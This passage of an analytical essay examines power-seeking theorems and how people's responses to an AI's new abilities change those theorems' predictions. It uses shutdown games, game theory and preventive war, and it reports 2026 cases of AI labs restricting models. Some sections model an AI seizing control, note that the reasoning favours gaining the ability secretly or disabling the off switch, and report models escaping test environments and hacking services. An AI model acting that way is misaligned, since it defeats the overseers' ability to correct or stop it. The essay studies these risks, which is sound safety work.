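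The theorem's conclusion sometimes still holds. For a robot that maximises its average reward, the usual four rewards make staying on optimal in 16 of the 24 arrangements and switching off optimal in 8. Now suppose the rewards are 0, 0.98, 0.99 and 1. In 12 of the 24 arrangements, the 0 falls on the Lab or the Yard. The robot can then average at most 0.91 by staying on, because the cleaner keeps moving it to the place with reward 0, and at least 0.98 by switching off. Over all 24 arrangements, switching off is optimal in 14 and staying on in 10. The theorem's conclusion is about every orbit, so this one counterexample shows that it fails here.

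Finally, an AI usually can't see what other people remember or what sort of people they are. Including them in the environment then gives a partially observable MDP, in which the agent has to infer part of the state. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalise to such environments but leave the proof to future work. Planning also becomes much harder. Zhu and Lin show that when the opponent is one of several known types, each with a short memory, the best response may need unlimited memory and is computationally hard to find.

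### Fixed models of people in robotics and games

Roboticists have long included people in their models of a robot's environment, but some early models left out people's reactions entirely. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, studied robots moving through crowds. If a robot predicts each pedestrian's path assuming the pedestrian will ignore it, then in a dense crowd every route seems to risk a collision, and the robot stops. This is known as the freezing robot problem. Forecasting each person separately doesn't solve it, even with greater accuracy, because the forecasts omit how people make room for one another.

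In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh and colleagues (2016) modelled how a human driver reacts to an autonomous car. They assumed that the driver would respond to the car's movements by maximising a reward function estimated from driving data. In simulation, the car found ways to use those responses. It merged in front of a driver to make them slow down, and at an intersection it backed up slightly to get the other driver to go first. The rule governing the driver's responses stayed fixed throughout. Modelling a person's reactions as part of the environment can therefore increase an AI's options, because the AI can influence that person.

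A model can include other agents' reactions and still get them wrong. Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, trained agents on a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. Agents trained with copies of themselves did well with those copies but much worse with people, because their training had in effect included the wrong partner. An agent trained with a fixed model that imitated recorded human play did better with people. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, got better results still without a human model, by training an agent with many artificial partners at different levels of skill.

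These experiments tested whether a human model was accurate enough to be useful, but an accurate model can also become inaccurate because of the AI's own policy. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) give the example of a self-driving car that chooses each day at random between a careful style and an aggressive one. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and the data will probably favour careful driving. Suppose a company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully. Other drivers find out and start cutting them off, as reports from real roads suggest some people do. Trips take longer, and careful driving loses some of its safety benefit. The original experiment measured the drivers' behaviour correctly, but only for a car whose style they couldn't predict.

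### Agents who keep learning

If the drivers learn only by watching the cars, an analyst can still write them into the environment by treating what they have learned as a form of memory. Suppose the gate's owner changes policy by a fixed rule, starting with the gate always open and raising the probability of locking it by 0.1 each time the robot gets through. That probability has eleven possible values, so the resulting MDP needs eleven copies of each place, one for each value.

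The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that each agent's transition function depends on the other agents' policies. If a learning AI's state leaves those policies out, the environment looks non-stationary to it when they change, meaning that the rules seem to shift even if the underlying game stays the same. Standard training methods assume that this doesn't happen. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call the assumption invalid when several agents learn at once, and say that it leads to poor behaviour, especially in social dilemmas. The power-seeking theorems are about policies that are optimal for the true transition function, so non-stationarity is mainly a reason to doubt that a trained AI will behave as they predict.

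Writing other agents into the environment gets harder when every agent is trying to model the others. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, starts by giving some probability to every computable environment and updates on what it observes. AIXI is not itself computable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses. This is an example of the grain-of-truth problem. A Bayesian agent's predictions are sure to become accurate if the truth is among its hypotheses, but an agent that considers a wide enough set of hypotheses to be interesting tends to be too complicated to appear in that set.

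The thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) solves a version of this problem with reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It constructs a class of environments, some of which contain other equally powerful Bayesian agents that reason over the same class. No real AI has such an oracle, but the construction suggests that another agent's intelligence does not prevent an analyst from treating it as part of the environment. Even a very intelligent agent's policy is a fixed function from histories to actions if everything it knows about the AI comes from watching what the AI does.

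### Agents who predict the AI's policy

Some agents could also learn about an AI by reading its source code, testing a copy of it, or being copies themselves. Bell and colleagues model this with a Newcomblike decision process, which is an MDP except that the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as on the state and action. T(s, a) becomes T(s, a, π), where π is now the AI's own policy.

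The name comes from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which an AI can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one. In Bell and colleagues' version, the transparent box is worth 5, and the opaque one is worth 10 if a predictor has filled it and nothing otherwise. If the AI's policy is to take only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills it with probability p. Taking only the opaque box is then worth 10p on average and taking both is worth 10p + 5, so taking both is better by 5 for any fixed p. But the policy as a whole is worth p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which is highest when p = 1, so the best policy is to always take only the opaque box.

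An analyst who treats the predictor as part of the environment, with p fixed at any value, gets an MDP in which the AI should take both boxes, which is the wrong answer. An ordinary MDP does work if the predictor instead guesses the AI's actual choice with a fixed accuracy and the AI can't randomise unpredictably. With 90% accuracy, for example, taking one box is worth 9 and taking both is worth 6. Bell and colleagues think their own version is more realistic for AI, since someone who has an AI's code may know its probabilities without knowing how a particular random choice will turn out.

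This breaks the fixed-environment assumption, but it affects the options argument differently than the Yard's owner did in the previous section. If the predictor responds only to the probabilities in the AI's policy, adding an action that the policy never uses changes neither the prediction nor the policy's value. An AI that chooses its whole policy at once, and is predicted accordingly, therefore can't lose by having more options, but an AI that chooses one action at a time can. Bell and colleagues prove that agents which learn the value of each action can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one whose actions are all best given that the agent is following that policy. If such an agent keeps exploring, the only policy it can settle on in Newcomb's problem is to take both boxes, for a payoff of 5. Without the option of taking the transparent box, it would get 10.

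The theorems' counting argument would need changes as well. Turner and colleagues define visit distributions using only policies that don't randomise, which is enough in an MDP because some such policy is always optimal. With a predictor, the best policy may have to randomise. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, the agent chooses between two cities. Death has already gone to the one where it predicts the agent will be, and the agent gets 10 for being in the other. Choosing either city with certainty earns 0, but tossing a coin earns 5 on average.

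Some environments depend on what an agent would have done in situations that never arose. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that runs a simulation of the agent at each step. The agent gains 1 point if it would have acted the same way had all its past rewards been zero, and loses 1 point otherwise. Two agents with identical histories can therefore get different rewards. The same kind of dependence arises when an overseer tests a copy of an AI on imaginary emergencies and uses the results to decide how much access to give the real one.

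Copies cause a similar problem even if nobody makes a prediction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes these as cases with "several approximately you-shaped pieces in the world". Suppose two identical AIs play the prisoner's dilemma once. If the twin is written into the environment with a fixed policy, defection is the best response, whatever that policy is. But the twin's policy is the AI's own policy, so if both always make the same choice, the available payoffs are 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Meulemans and colleagues design agents that account for this by forming beliefs about a whole "universe" that includes themselves. These agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Decision theorists have long disputed whether it is rational to reason like this. Such agents pose a difficulty for the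 power-seeking theorems because their beliefs don't separate into a policy and a transition function.

Work on agents that can handle such environments is at an early stage. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that judges each option by its worst case over a set of hypotheses. The agent chooses the best policy in Newcomb's problem, but so far it handles only problems with a single state, whereas the power-seeking theorems are about which states an agent moves towards.

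### Folding in everyone at once

Even when folding is exact for each agent separately, the results may not be compatible. Suppose two of the deferential friends in Tarsney's pizza example, Ana and Ben, are choosing among three pizzas. To measure Ana's power, we fold in Ben, whose policy is to accept whatever she suggests, so she can get any of the three with certainty. If we don't know her tastes and treat each pizza's value as an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1, her POWER is 3/4, the average of the largest of three draws. Folding in Ana gives Ben 3/4 too. Neither could have more POWER if the other were absent.

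Each calculation is correct but assumes that the other person will defer. In Ana's MDP, her optimal policy is to ask for her favourite and stick to it, but in Ben's MDP, she accepts anything. Both have absolute power over the order, but if they want different pizzas and both follow their optimal policies, at least one of them won't get the pizza their calculation predicted.

The same caution applies to an AI whose users approve whatever it proposes. Modelling those users as part of the environment gives the AI a great deal of power, which is accurate only while they keep approving. If they would stop after a few bad proposals, the analyst can add a record of past proposals to the state. If they would stop on learning that the AI had become able to act without their approval, the state must also record what the AI is able to do. Otherwise, a single transition function can't describe the users'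 behaviour both before and after the AI gains that ability. Adding this record gives a valid MDP, but gaining the ability can then lose the AI its users' approval, so the theorems can no longer be applied as if the extra option had no downside.

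## Testing whether others respond to what the AI could do

Users are responding to an AI's options if they would stop approving its proposals once it could act without their approval. One way to test for this is to imagine two AIs that behave identically, although one could do more. If people who can see that difference would treat the two differently, extra options may do harm. The test for response to goals is whether people could tell apart two AIs with the same abilities and record but different goals, and would treat them differently.

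### An ability that prompts shutdown

Suppose an AI does useful work for the people who run it. When they leave it running and it works, it gets a payoff of 3 and so do they. They can also shut it down, which gives both sides 0. The AI may gain the ability to seize control, perhaps by obtaining the passwords to the systems it runs on, and people can see whether it has. Seizing control would give the AI 5 and people −5. Events happen in this order:

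1. The AI gains the ability or doesn't, and people see which.
2. People leave the AI running or shut it down.
3. If it is still running, the AI works or, if it can, seizes control.

Without the ability, the AI can only work, so people leave it running and both sides get 3. If we treat people's policy of leaving it running as a fixed part of the environment, the ability raises the AI's optimal value from 3 to 5. The ability also seems risk-free, because the AI could ignore it and still get 3.

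But people can work out what happens at the last step. An AI that is still running and has the ability gets 5 by seizing control and 3 by working, so it will seize control. Leaving it running gives people −5 and shutting it down gives them 0, so they shut it down. Having the ability therefore leaves the AI 3 worse off.

The result doesn't depend on solving the game from the end, which game theorists call backward induction. Once the AI visibly has the ability, people shut it down in every Nash equilibrium. If there were any chance that people would leave it running, the AI's best plan would be to seize control, and their best response to that plan would be to shut it down.

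As with the robot's shortcut, leaving the ability unused doesn't help. The policy of always working earns 3 without the ability and 0 with it.

If people think the AI would seize control with probability p, leaving it running is worth 3(1 − p) − 5p = 3 − 8p to them, which is positive only when p is below 3/8. So even an AI that would never seize control gets 0 if people put the chance at 40%. It would keep its 3 if it could visibly commit to not using the ability, but this AI has no way to do that.

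Whether the AI loses anything, and how much, depends on what people can see and do. Suppose they notice the ability with probability q and otherwise suspect nothing. The AI then gets 5(1 − q) on average, which is more than 3 if q is below 2/5. Or suppose people always notice but can also respond more mildly, such as by supervising the AI closely, so that it can't seize control and both sides get 2. They would choose supervision over shutdown, and the ability would reduce the AI's payoff by only 1.

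### Folding the response in

We can still include people's response by recording in the state whether the AI has the ability. Suppose the AI begins in a state called Start and moves either to Ordinary, where it runs without the ability, or to Able, where it runs with it. Three further states, Work, Off and Control, are permanent. From Ordinary, the AI can go to Work or switch itself off. Which permanent states it can reach from Able depends on people's policy. If each state's reward is again an independent, uniform draw between 0 and 1, POWER is the average of the largest of one, two or three draws, depending on how many permanent states the AI can reach.

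| People's policy | Reachable from Ordinary | POWER at Ordinary | Reachable from Able | POWER at Able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every AI running | Work, Off | 2/3 | Work, Off, Control | 3/4 |
| Shut down any AI with the ability | Work, Off | 2/3 | Off | 1/2 |

The theorems of Turner and colleagues hold in both MDPs but give opposite rankings of the two states. If people leave every AI running, Able contains a copy of everything Ordinary offers, so by Proposition 6.6 it has at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions. If people shut down any AI with the ability, Ordinary contains a copy of the little that Able offers, and the ranking reverses. In that case, by Proposition 6.9, choosing at Start to stay without the ability leads to at least as much POWER and is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions. If the AI cares only about where it ends up,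 no goal makes gaining the ability strictly better, because gaining it leads to Off, which the AI can also reach from Ordinary.

People who know nothing about the AI's goals still have a reason to shut it down if it can seize control and to leave it running if it can't. In the original example, they shut it down because they knew it preferred control, but a fixed transition function needs them to do so whatever it wants. Suppose they think the AI is equally likely to favour any of the outcomes it can reach. With the ability to seize control, it will do so, work or switch itself off with probability 1/3 each. That gives people an average of (−5 + 3 + 0)/3, or −2/3, so they do better to shut it down. Without the ability, it will work or switch itself off with probability 1/2 each. That gives people 1.5 on average, so they leave it running.

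The theorem therefore still holds, but the step from "more capability" to "more options" fails. The options in an MDP are the things an agent can bring about, given how everything around it behaves. The ability to seize control adds no options if people shut the AI down before it can use that ability. Someone who uses the theorem to predict that an AI will seek a capability, such as money or copies of itself, also has to show that the AI will have more options after people have reacted.

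This doesn't make the prediction reassuring. Suppose we add another state in which the AI has the ability and people don't shut it down, either because they don't know about the ability or because the switch no longer works. From there the AI can reach Work, Off and Control, so this state has POWER of 3/4, more than Ordinary or Able. The theorem therefore favours gaining the ability secretly or disabling the switch first, if the AI can do either, even though it counts against gaining the ability openly.

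An analysis of shutdown can easily treat people's response as a given quantity, as Clark (2026) does in *The Veto Variable*. Clark argues that people's power to override an AI hinders almost any goal the AI might have, if the AI treats its goal as settled and doesn't expect overrides to correct its mistakes. The central claim is that such an AI expects to achieve less the more inclined people are to intervene, if their capacity to intervene, the resources they supply and the typical damage from an intervention all stay the same. In the example here, an AI that people shut down with probability v expects 3 − 3v from working, so a lower v is better for it, as Clark claims.

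But the AI can't lower v while everything else stays the same. Before it has the ability, v is 0, and gaining the ability visibly raises v to 1. Clark limits the central claim to one quantity at a time, and treats whether a particular way of weakening people's veto benefits the AI as a separate question that depends on what it would gain and lose. Clark also notes that the accounting covers a single round and can't represent moves and countermoves, and that an AI has little to recover by managing a veto people are already unlikely to use. The AI in the example has nothing to recover, so its only possible incentive is the extra 2 from seizing control.

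### When people respond to goals

People who shut down every AI with a certain ability do so regardless of its goal. If they respond to the AI's goal instead, the transition function varies with that goal, as it did when the Yard's owner locked out robots that preferred the Yard.

Three outcomes, called Off, A and B, are enough to show the effect on the count of goals. An AI that stays on can choose either A or B. Each goal assigns one unit of reward to a single outcome, so there are three possible goals. People may interfere by keeping the AI out of whichever of A or B it wants, leaving it only the other, which is worth nothing to it.

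| Where the reward is | Nobody interferes | People keep AIs that want B out of B | People also keep AIs that want A out of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Switch off | Switch off | Switch off |
| A | Stay on | Stay on | Tie |
| B | Stay on | Tie | Tie |
| Stay on against switch off | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

An AI that can't have what it wants gets 0 either way, so those entries are ties. Turner and Tadepalli define "most" by comparing how many goals strictly favour each side, so ties don't count. When people block only B, at least as many goals still favour staying on as favour switching off, but the 2-to-1 result no longer holds. When people block both, even that weaker statement is false.

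If others block only B, the count is the same as in a fixed environment where B is closed to every AI, because only an AI with its reward at B would go there. No fixed environment gives a count of 0 to 1. If staying on always ends in A or B and the same rules apply to every AI, at least one of the two can be reached with positive probability, and an AI with its reward there would prefer to stay on. A ban that applies to every AI can therefore be written into the transition function, and the theorem then applies with fewer options, but a ban that depends on the AI's reward can't be handled this way.

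Because of the ties, small changes in the AI's incentives can change these counts. If staying on takes a little effort, the AI prefers to switch off in every tied case, and the counts become 1 to 2 and 0 to 3. If the AI instead gets a little reward for running, both counts return to 2 to 1.

People also have to succeed every time at spotting and stopping the goals they object to. If they keep an AI that wants B from reaching B nine times in ten, its expected value is still 0.1 from staying on and 0 from switching off. It therefore does better by staying on, and the count goes back to 2 to 1.

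People's interference can be less reliable when the AI does have something to lose. Suppose the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, as in Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man example. Without interference, 4 of the six possible arrangements favour staying on and 2 favour switching off. Now suppose people block an AI's favourite outcome with probability b, whether that is A or B, and the AI has to decide whether to stay on before it finds out. With 10 on A, 5 on Off and 0 on B, staying on is worth 10(1 − b) and switching off is worth 5. The same is true with A and B exchanged. If b is above 1/2, these two arrangements favour switching off instead, so the count becomes 2 to 4. If b is below 1/2, it stays at 4 to 2. So people can reverse the prediction without being perfect, but they have to stop most of the AIs they object to by judging what those AIs want.

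### Games in which extra options never hurt

Extra options are harmless in a fixed environment, and also in some games where the other players respond. Game theorists have mostly studied this as a question about information. Gossner (2010) shows in *Ability and knowledge* that a player who knows more has more strategies, because it can make its choice depend on what it knows. He also proves the converse, that if some players have more strategies in one game than in another, we can represent the difference as those players being better informed. Findings about when knowledge hurts a player are therefore relevant to when extra options do.

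Knowledge can hurt in several ways. In *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997) give examples in which information benefits everyone, only the player who receives it, only a player who doesn't, or nobody. They find that the only games free of such effects are zero-sum games in which the players share the same beliefs.

#### Two players with opposed interests

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the others lose. The argument that options can't hurt in a two-player zero-sum game is almost as short as the one for MDPs:

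1. Every strategy guarantees the AI some payoff, namely the least it could get from that strategy whatever its opponent does.
2. In equilibrium, the AI gets the highest guarantee that any of its strategies provides, including strategies that randomise.
3. An extra option leaves the old strategies and their guarantees in place, because each guarantee already allows for the opponent's most damaging response. The highest guarantee therefore can't fall.

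Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) use this kind of argument in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* to show that giving information to only one player never lowers that player's payoff, even if the opponent knows the player has been informed and changes its strategy in response.

In the shutdown example, gaining the ability to seize control could hurt the AI because people had been letting it run, which benefited both sides. If people's payoff were always the exact opposite of the AI's, they would shut it down from the start, and gaining that ability would not leave it worse off. The options argument is therefore stronger for an AI in open conflict with a single opponent than for one whose position depends on other people's trust.

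The extra option has to belong to the AI alone. In an example from Lehrer and Rosenberg, two players each choose between two moves in a game that has two equally likely versions. In both versions, player 1 gets 1 if both players choose their first move. In one version, it also gets 1 if both choose their second. Otherwise it gets 0. Player 2 loses whatever player 1 gains.

| Who knows which version they are playing | Player 1's equilibrium payoff |
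|---|---|
| Neither player | 1/3 |
| Player 1 only | 1/2 |
| Both players | 1/4 |

Player 1 gains from a private discovery but would rather have no discovery than one its opponent also gets. An AI that develops a technique its rival can copy may be in the same position.

The guarantee also fails with a third player. We can make the shutdown example zero-sum by adding a bystander who never acts, and who loses 6 when the AI works and gets 0 otherwise. Nothing changes for the AI or the people running it, so the ability still lowers the AI's payoff by 3. Shared beliefs matter too, because if two players disagree about how likely the possible versions of a game are, the payoffs they expect may not add up to zero even when the actual payoffs do. Bassan and colleagues show that small departures from either condition can make a player refuse information.

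#### Options nobody else knows about

Suppose chance, rather than the AI, determines whether the AI gains the ability to seize control, and only the AI learns the result. People know only the probability, r, that it has the ability. An AI with the ability will use it if people leave it running, so leaving it running is worth 3 − 8r to them.

| Probability r | What people do | AI with the ability gets | AI without it gets |
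|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Leave it running | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | Shut it down | 0 | 0 |

In both rows, the AI with the ability does at least as well as the one without it. People can't tell the two apart, so they treat them the same way. The AI with the ability could therefore copy the other's actions and get the same results, as in an MDP.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that the usual examples of harmful information wrongly compare the equilibria of two separate games, when both situations should be part of one larger game. In that larger game, a player who learns more while everyone else's information stays the same can't be worse off in equilibrium. As Lehrer and Rosenberg summarise the lesson, a player may prefer not to receive information because the others would know about it.

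Neyman's comparison shows whether an AI benefits from an ability when people's knowledge stays the same. But someone predicting whether an AI will acquire an ability in full view needs to compare the separate games, because visibly acquiring it changes what people know.

Even a secret option can harm an AI, because people may suspect that the AI has it. When r rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the payoff to an AI without the ability falls from 3 to 0. Proof that it lacks the ability would be worth up to 3 to that AI.

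Secrecy also stops working if people know that the AI can acquire the ability at any time, without giving anything up and without being noticed. If there were any chance that people would leave the AI running, it would do better with the ability, so they should expect it to have the ability. In equilibrium, they shut it down. The secret state with POWER of 3/4 is therefore available to an AI only while people think the AI is unlikely enough to be in that state.

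#### Players who agree on the best outcome

Extra options might also seem harmless when everyone wants the same thing. *Positive value of information in games* makes this precise for games in which one combination of payoffs is the best available for every player. That combination is a Nash equilibrium payoff, and it is at least as good for everyone as any equilibrium they could have had with less information. The players can have different goals as long as they agree on what is best.

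The shutdown example fails this condition because the AI would most like to seize control, while people would most like it to work. If seizing control were worth only 2 to the AI, both sides would most like the AI to work, and the condition would hold. The condition can't be relaxed much in general. For a broad class of possible payoffs with no single combination that is best for every player, *Positive value of information in games* proves that some game with those payoffs gives a player reason to prefer an equilibrium with less information.

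Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists, not that the players will reach it. Suppose seizing control is worth 2 to the AI and people can see that it has the ability. In one Nash equilibrium, they leave it running and it does its work. In another, they shut it down because they expect it to seize control. The AI then never gets to act, so it gains nothing by changing its plan, and people never find out that they were wrong. If they knew the AI's payoffs, they could rule out this equilibrium, since an AI that is still running would rather work. Otherwise, the mistrust can last indefinitely.

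Knowing each other's payoffs doesn't always solve the problem either. Suppose an AI and an engineer repair a machine together and receive the same payoff. The AI knows one procedure, the engineer follows it too, and each gets 3. The AI then learns a better procedure that the engineer also knows. They must choose a procedure at the same time, without talking. If both use the new one, each gets 5, but if they use different ones, the repair fails and each gets 0.

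It is an equilibrium for both to use the new procedure or for both to use the old one. There is also an equilibrium in which each uses the old procedure with probability 5/8 and the new one with probability 3/8. It gives them 15/8 on average, well below the 3 they got before the AI learned anything. They may do even worse if they don't reach an equilibrium, for example if the AI switches while the engineer sticks to the old procedure. The better procedure can therefore leave both worse off even though neither distrusts the other's motives. Bassan and colleagues likewise find that information can do harm in coordination games, where one might expect public information to help. A short message before the AI and the engineer start could prevent the loss, as long as each believes that the other will act on it.

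## Looking for such responses in practice

States have sometimes attacked a rival because it was about to become stronger, before it had used any of that new strength. Political scientists call this preventive war, and their theory of it is the best-developed account of why anyone would respond to another's options. The theory includes a condition for when attacking is worthwhile.

### The logic of preventive war

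War destroys things that both sides could have shared, so there is normally some peaceful deal that each would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why two states can fail to reach such a deal even if each knows how strong the other is and what it wants. A state that is growing stronger can promise to respect today's terms, but nobody will enforce that promise, and the state will soon be able to demand better terms. Its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. It may do so simply because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept from a stronger neighbour, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later.

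Powell (2006) derives a condition for this in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Suppose two states divide an annual income of 1. The rising state would win a war with probability p this year and p + Δ from next year on. The winner takes all the income, but war permanently destroys a fraction d of it.

1. If the declining state fights now, it expects (1 − p)(1 − d) a year.
2. If it waits, the rising state will soon be able to get (p + Δ)(1 − d) a year by fighting, and won't settle for less. That leaves the declining state at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d) a year from next year on. This year it can get at most 1, if the rising state concedes everything.
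3. For very patient states, one good year hardly matters. Fighting is then better when (1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d), which simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d.

The starting odds cancel out, so the condition depends only on how far the odds are about to shift and how much a war would destroy. If war destroys a fifth of the income, the shift has to be more than 0.25. If war destroys half, the shift would have to be more than 1, which is impossible.

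Suppose d is 0.2 and the rising state's chance of winning is now 0.3. With a discount rate of 0.95, an income of 1 a year forever is worth 20, and fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 20 = 11.2 to the declining state.

| The rising state's chance of winning | Most the declining state can get by waiting | Does it attack now? |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 0.5 next year | 12.4 | No |
| Jumps to 0.6 next year | 10.9 | Yes |
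| Climbs to 0.6 in six equal yearly steps | 12.9 | No |

In the second row, a permanent split of 0.65 to 0.35 in the declining state's favour would leave both states better off than war, because fighting now gives them 0.56 and 0.24 a year. But once the rising state's chance of winning reaches 0.6, it can get 0.48 a year by fighting, so it won't keep accepting 0.35. In the third row, the rising state ends up just as strong, but it can hand over the whole income for six years instead of one, and it would rather do that than fight. This is why Powell attributes these wars to shifts in power that are both large and rapid.

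Fearon adds that a rising state can benefit from limiting its own strength if doing so prevents an attack. He suggests that European powers followed this logic when a state that had gained territory let its rivals make gains too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's claim that resources are never detrimental is false for a state whose added strength would provoke an attack.

### How often rivals act on it

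Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the Great Powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if Taylor was right, a list of wars leaves out the times when a state grew stronger and nobody attacked it, so we can't use it to estimate how often growing strength provokes an attack.

The motive also rarely seems to be enough by itself, as the political scientist Jack Levy has argued. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power, and Fearon thinks this made them much more willing to risk a war. But they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so Fearon concludes that the fear probably combined with other causes.

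Rivals sometimes give way. Britain let the United States overtake it around the turn of the twentieth century without a war. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany as it rearmed in the 1930s, which Powell attributes partly to deep uncertainty about what Hitler wanted. After he occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became much surer that it could not satisfy him. By then it was responding to Germany's actions and to what they revealed about its goals.

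So states do sometimes respond to options, but the historical record doesn't support writing an automatic attack into a model whenever someone becomes stronger.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states approaching superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any of them reaches it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) hope that the threat of something milder than war would prevent a bid for dominance, a proposal they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

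*Superintelligence Strategy*, a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter, explains that a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it, and could then undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it, and could endanger everyone's. Its rivals are in danger either way, so they would probably threaten to sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack, or actually sabotage it. The threat alone might stop the project. The rivals would be responding to the state's options, and even a state with good intentions could provoke them, since it might still lose control.

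Sabotage should destroy less of what is at stake than war would, so Powell's condition suggests that a much smaller shift in the odds could justify it. If stopping a rival destroyed only 5% of what was at stake, a shift of little more than 0.05 would be enough. The comparison is loose, because sabotage may only delay a project, whereas the war in Powell's model settles the matter permanently.

Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* lists objections from three research organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They include these:

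- **Rivals may not see enough.** They can't respond to a project they don't know about, and they may misjudge one they do.
- **The red lines are unclear.** AI often improves in small steps. As with the state that grew stronger over six years, no single step may be worth a fight, even if the total change would be.
- **Sabotage could escalate.** The target might retaliate, which raises the expected cost and with it the size of shift that would justify acting.
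- **The nuclear analogy is weak.** Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack. MAIM threatens an attack on something a rival is still building, which is closer to preventive war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think the impulse to sabotage exists anyway, and that the task is to find measures that make it stabilising. The claim about passivity may be right when a rival is on the verge of an obvious breakthrough. It is less plausible when progress is slow and its military value is unclear, and the 1930s show that powerful states can stay passive for years. The proposal is also hard to test by watching for sabotage, because there would be none if deterrence worked.

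### Restrictions on AI models

An AI company can restrict one of its own models without starting a war, so it should take less to make the company respond. It is hard to tell whether the company is responding to what the model could do or to what it has already done.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that monitors had detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI investigated and closed the gap before resuming training and evaluation.

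This was mainly a response to an action, and an ordinary MDP can include such a response if the state records the breach. But OpenAI paused its most capable models as a group after one model escaped. For any model in that group that had done nothing wrong, the pause was a response to what it might be able to do.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for OpenAI's earlier two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. The first is that in July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes. The second is early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. When *Pacing model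 development* came out, OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run.

The incident and the measurement came too close together to tell which caused the pause. One of the new rules is easier to interpret. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including outside training and evaluation. That requirement would not have applied to a weaker model with the same record.

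Anthropic's decision not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally is an even clearer case. The model's system card, a report published with its announcement in April 2026, describes a "striking leap" in the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Because of this, Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners for cyber defence, though its own scaling policy did not require the restriction. The system card also mentions rare cases of Anthropic's models taking actions they were clearly not allowed to take, but it gives the model's cyber ability as the reason for the release decision.

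Anthropic was worried about what people might do with the model, whereas the shutdown example was about what an AI might do by itself. The effect could be similar for an AI that wants to keep its options open, because access shrinks in both cases.

#### The export controls of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released the same model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it recounts in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) calls the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to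 advanced AI.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. In one case, they also got it to produce code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the exploit. The government's order still covered only the two new models.

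This is close to the comparison proposed in the previous section, between two AIs that behave identically although one could do more. If Anthropic's tests are right, the behaviour in the Amazon report can't explain why the government singled out Fable, but the abilities its safeguards block might, since officials feared that hostile users could unlock them.

Politics might also explain the government's response. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Some of the response may therefore have been to the developer rather than the model.

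### When capability brings wider use

None of these restrictions kept capable models out of use for long. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a better filter for the behaviour in the Amazon report. Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, more than 100 US companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to future models.

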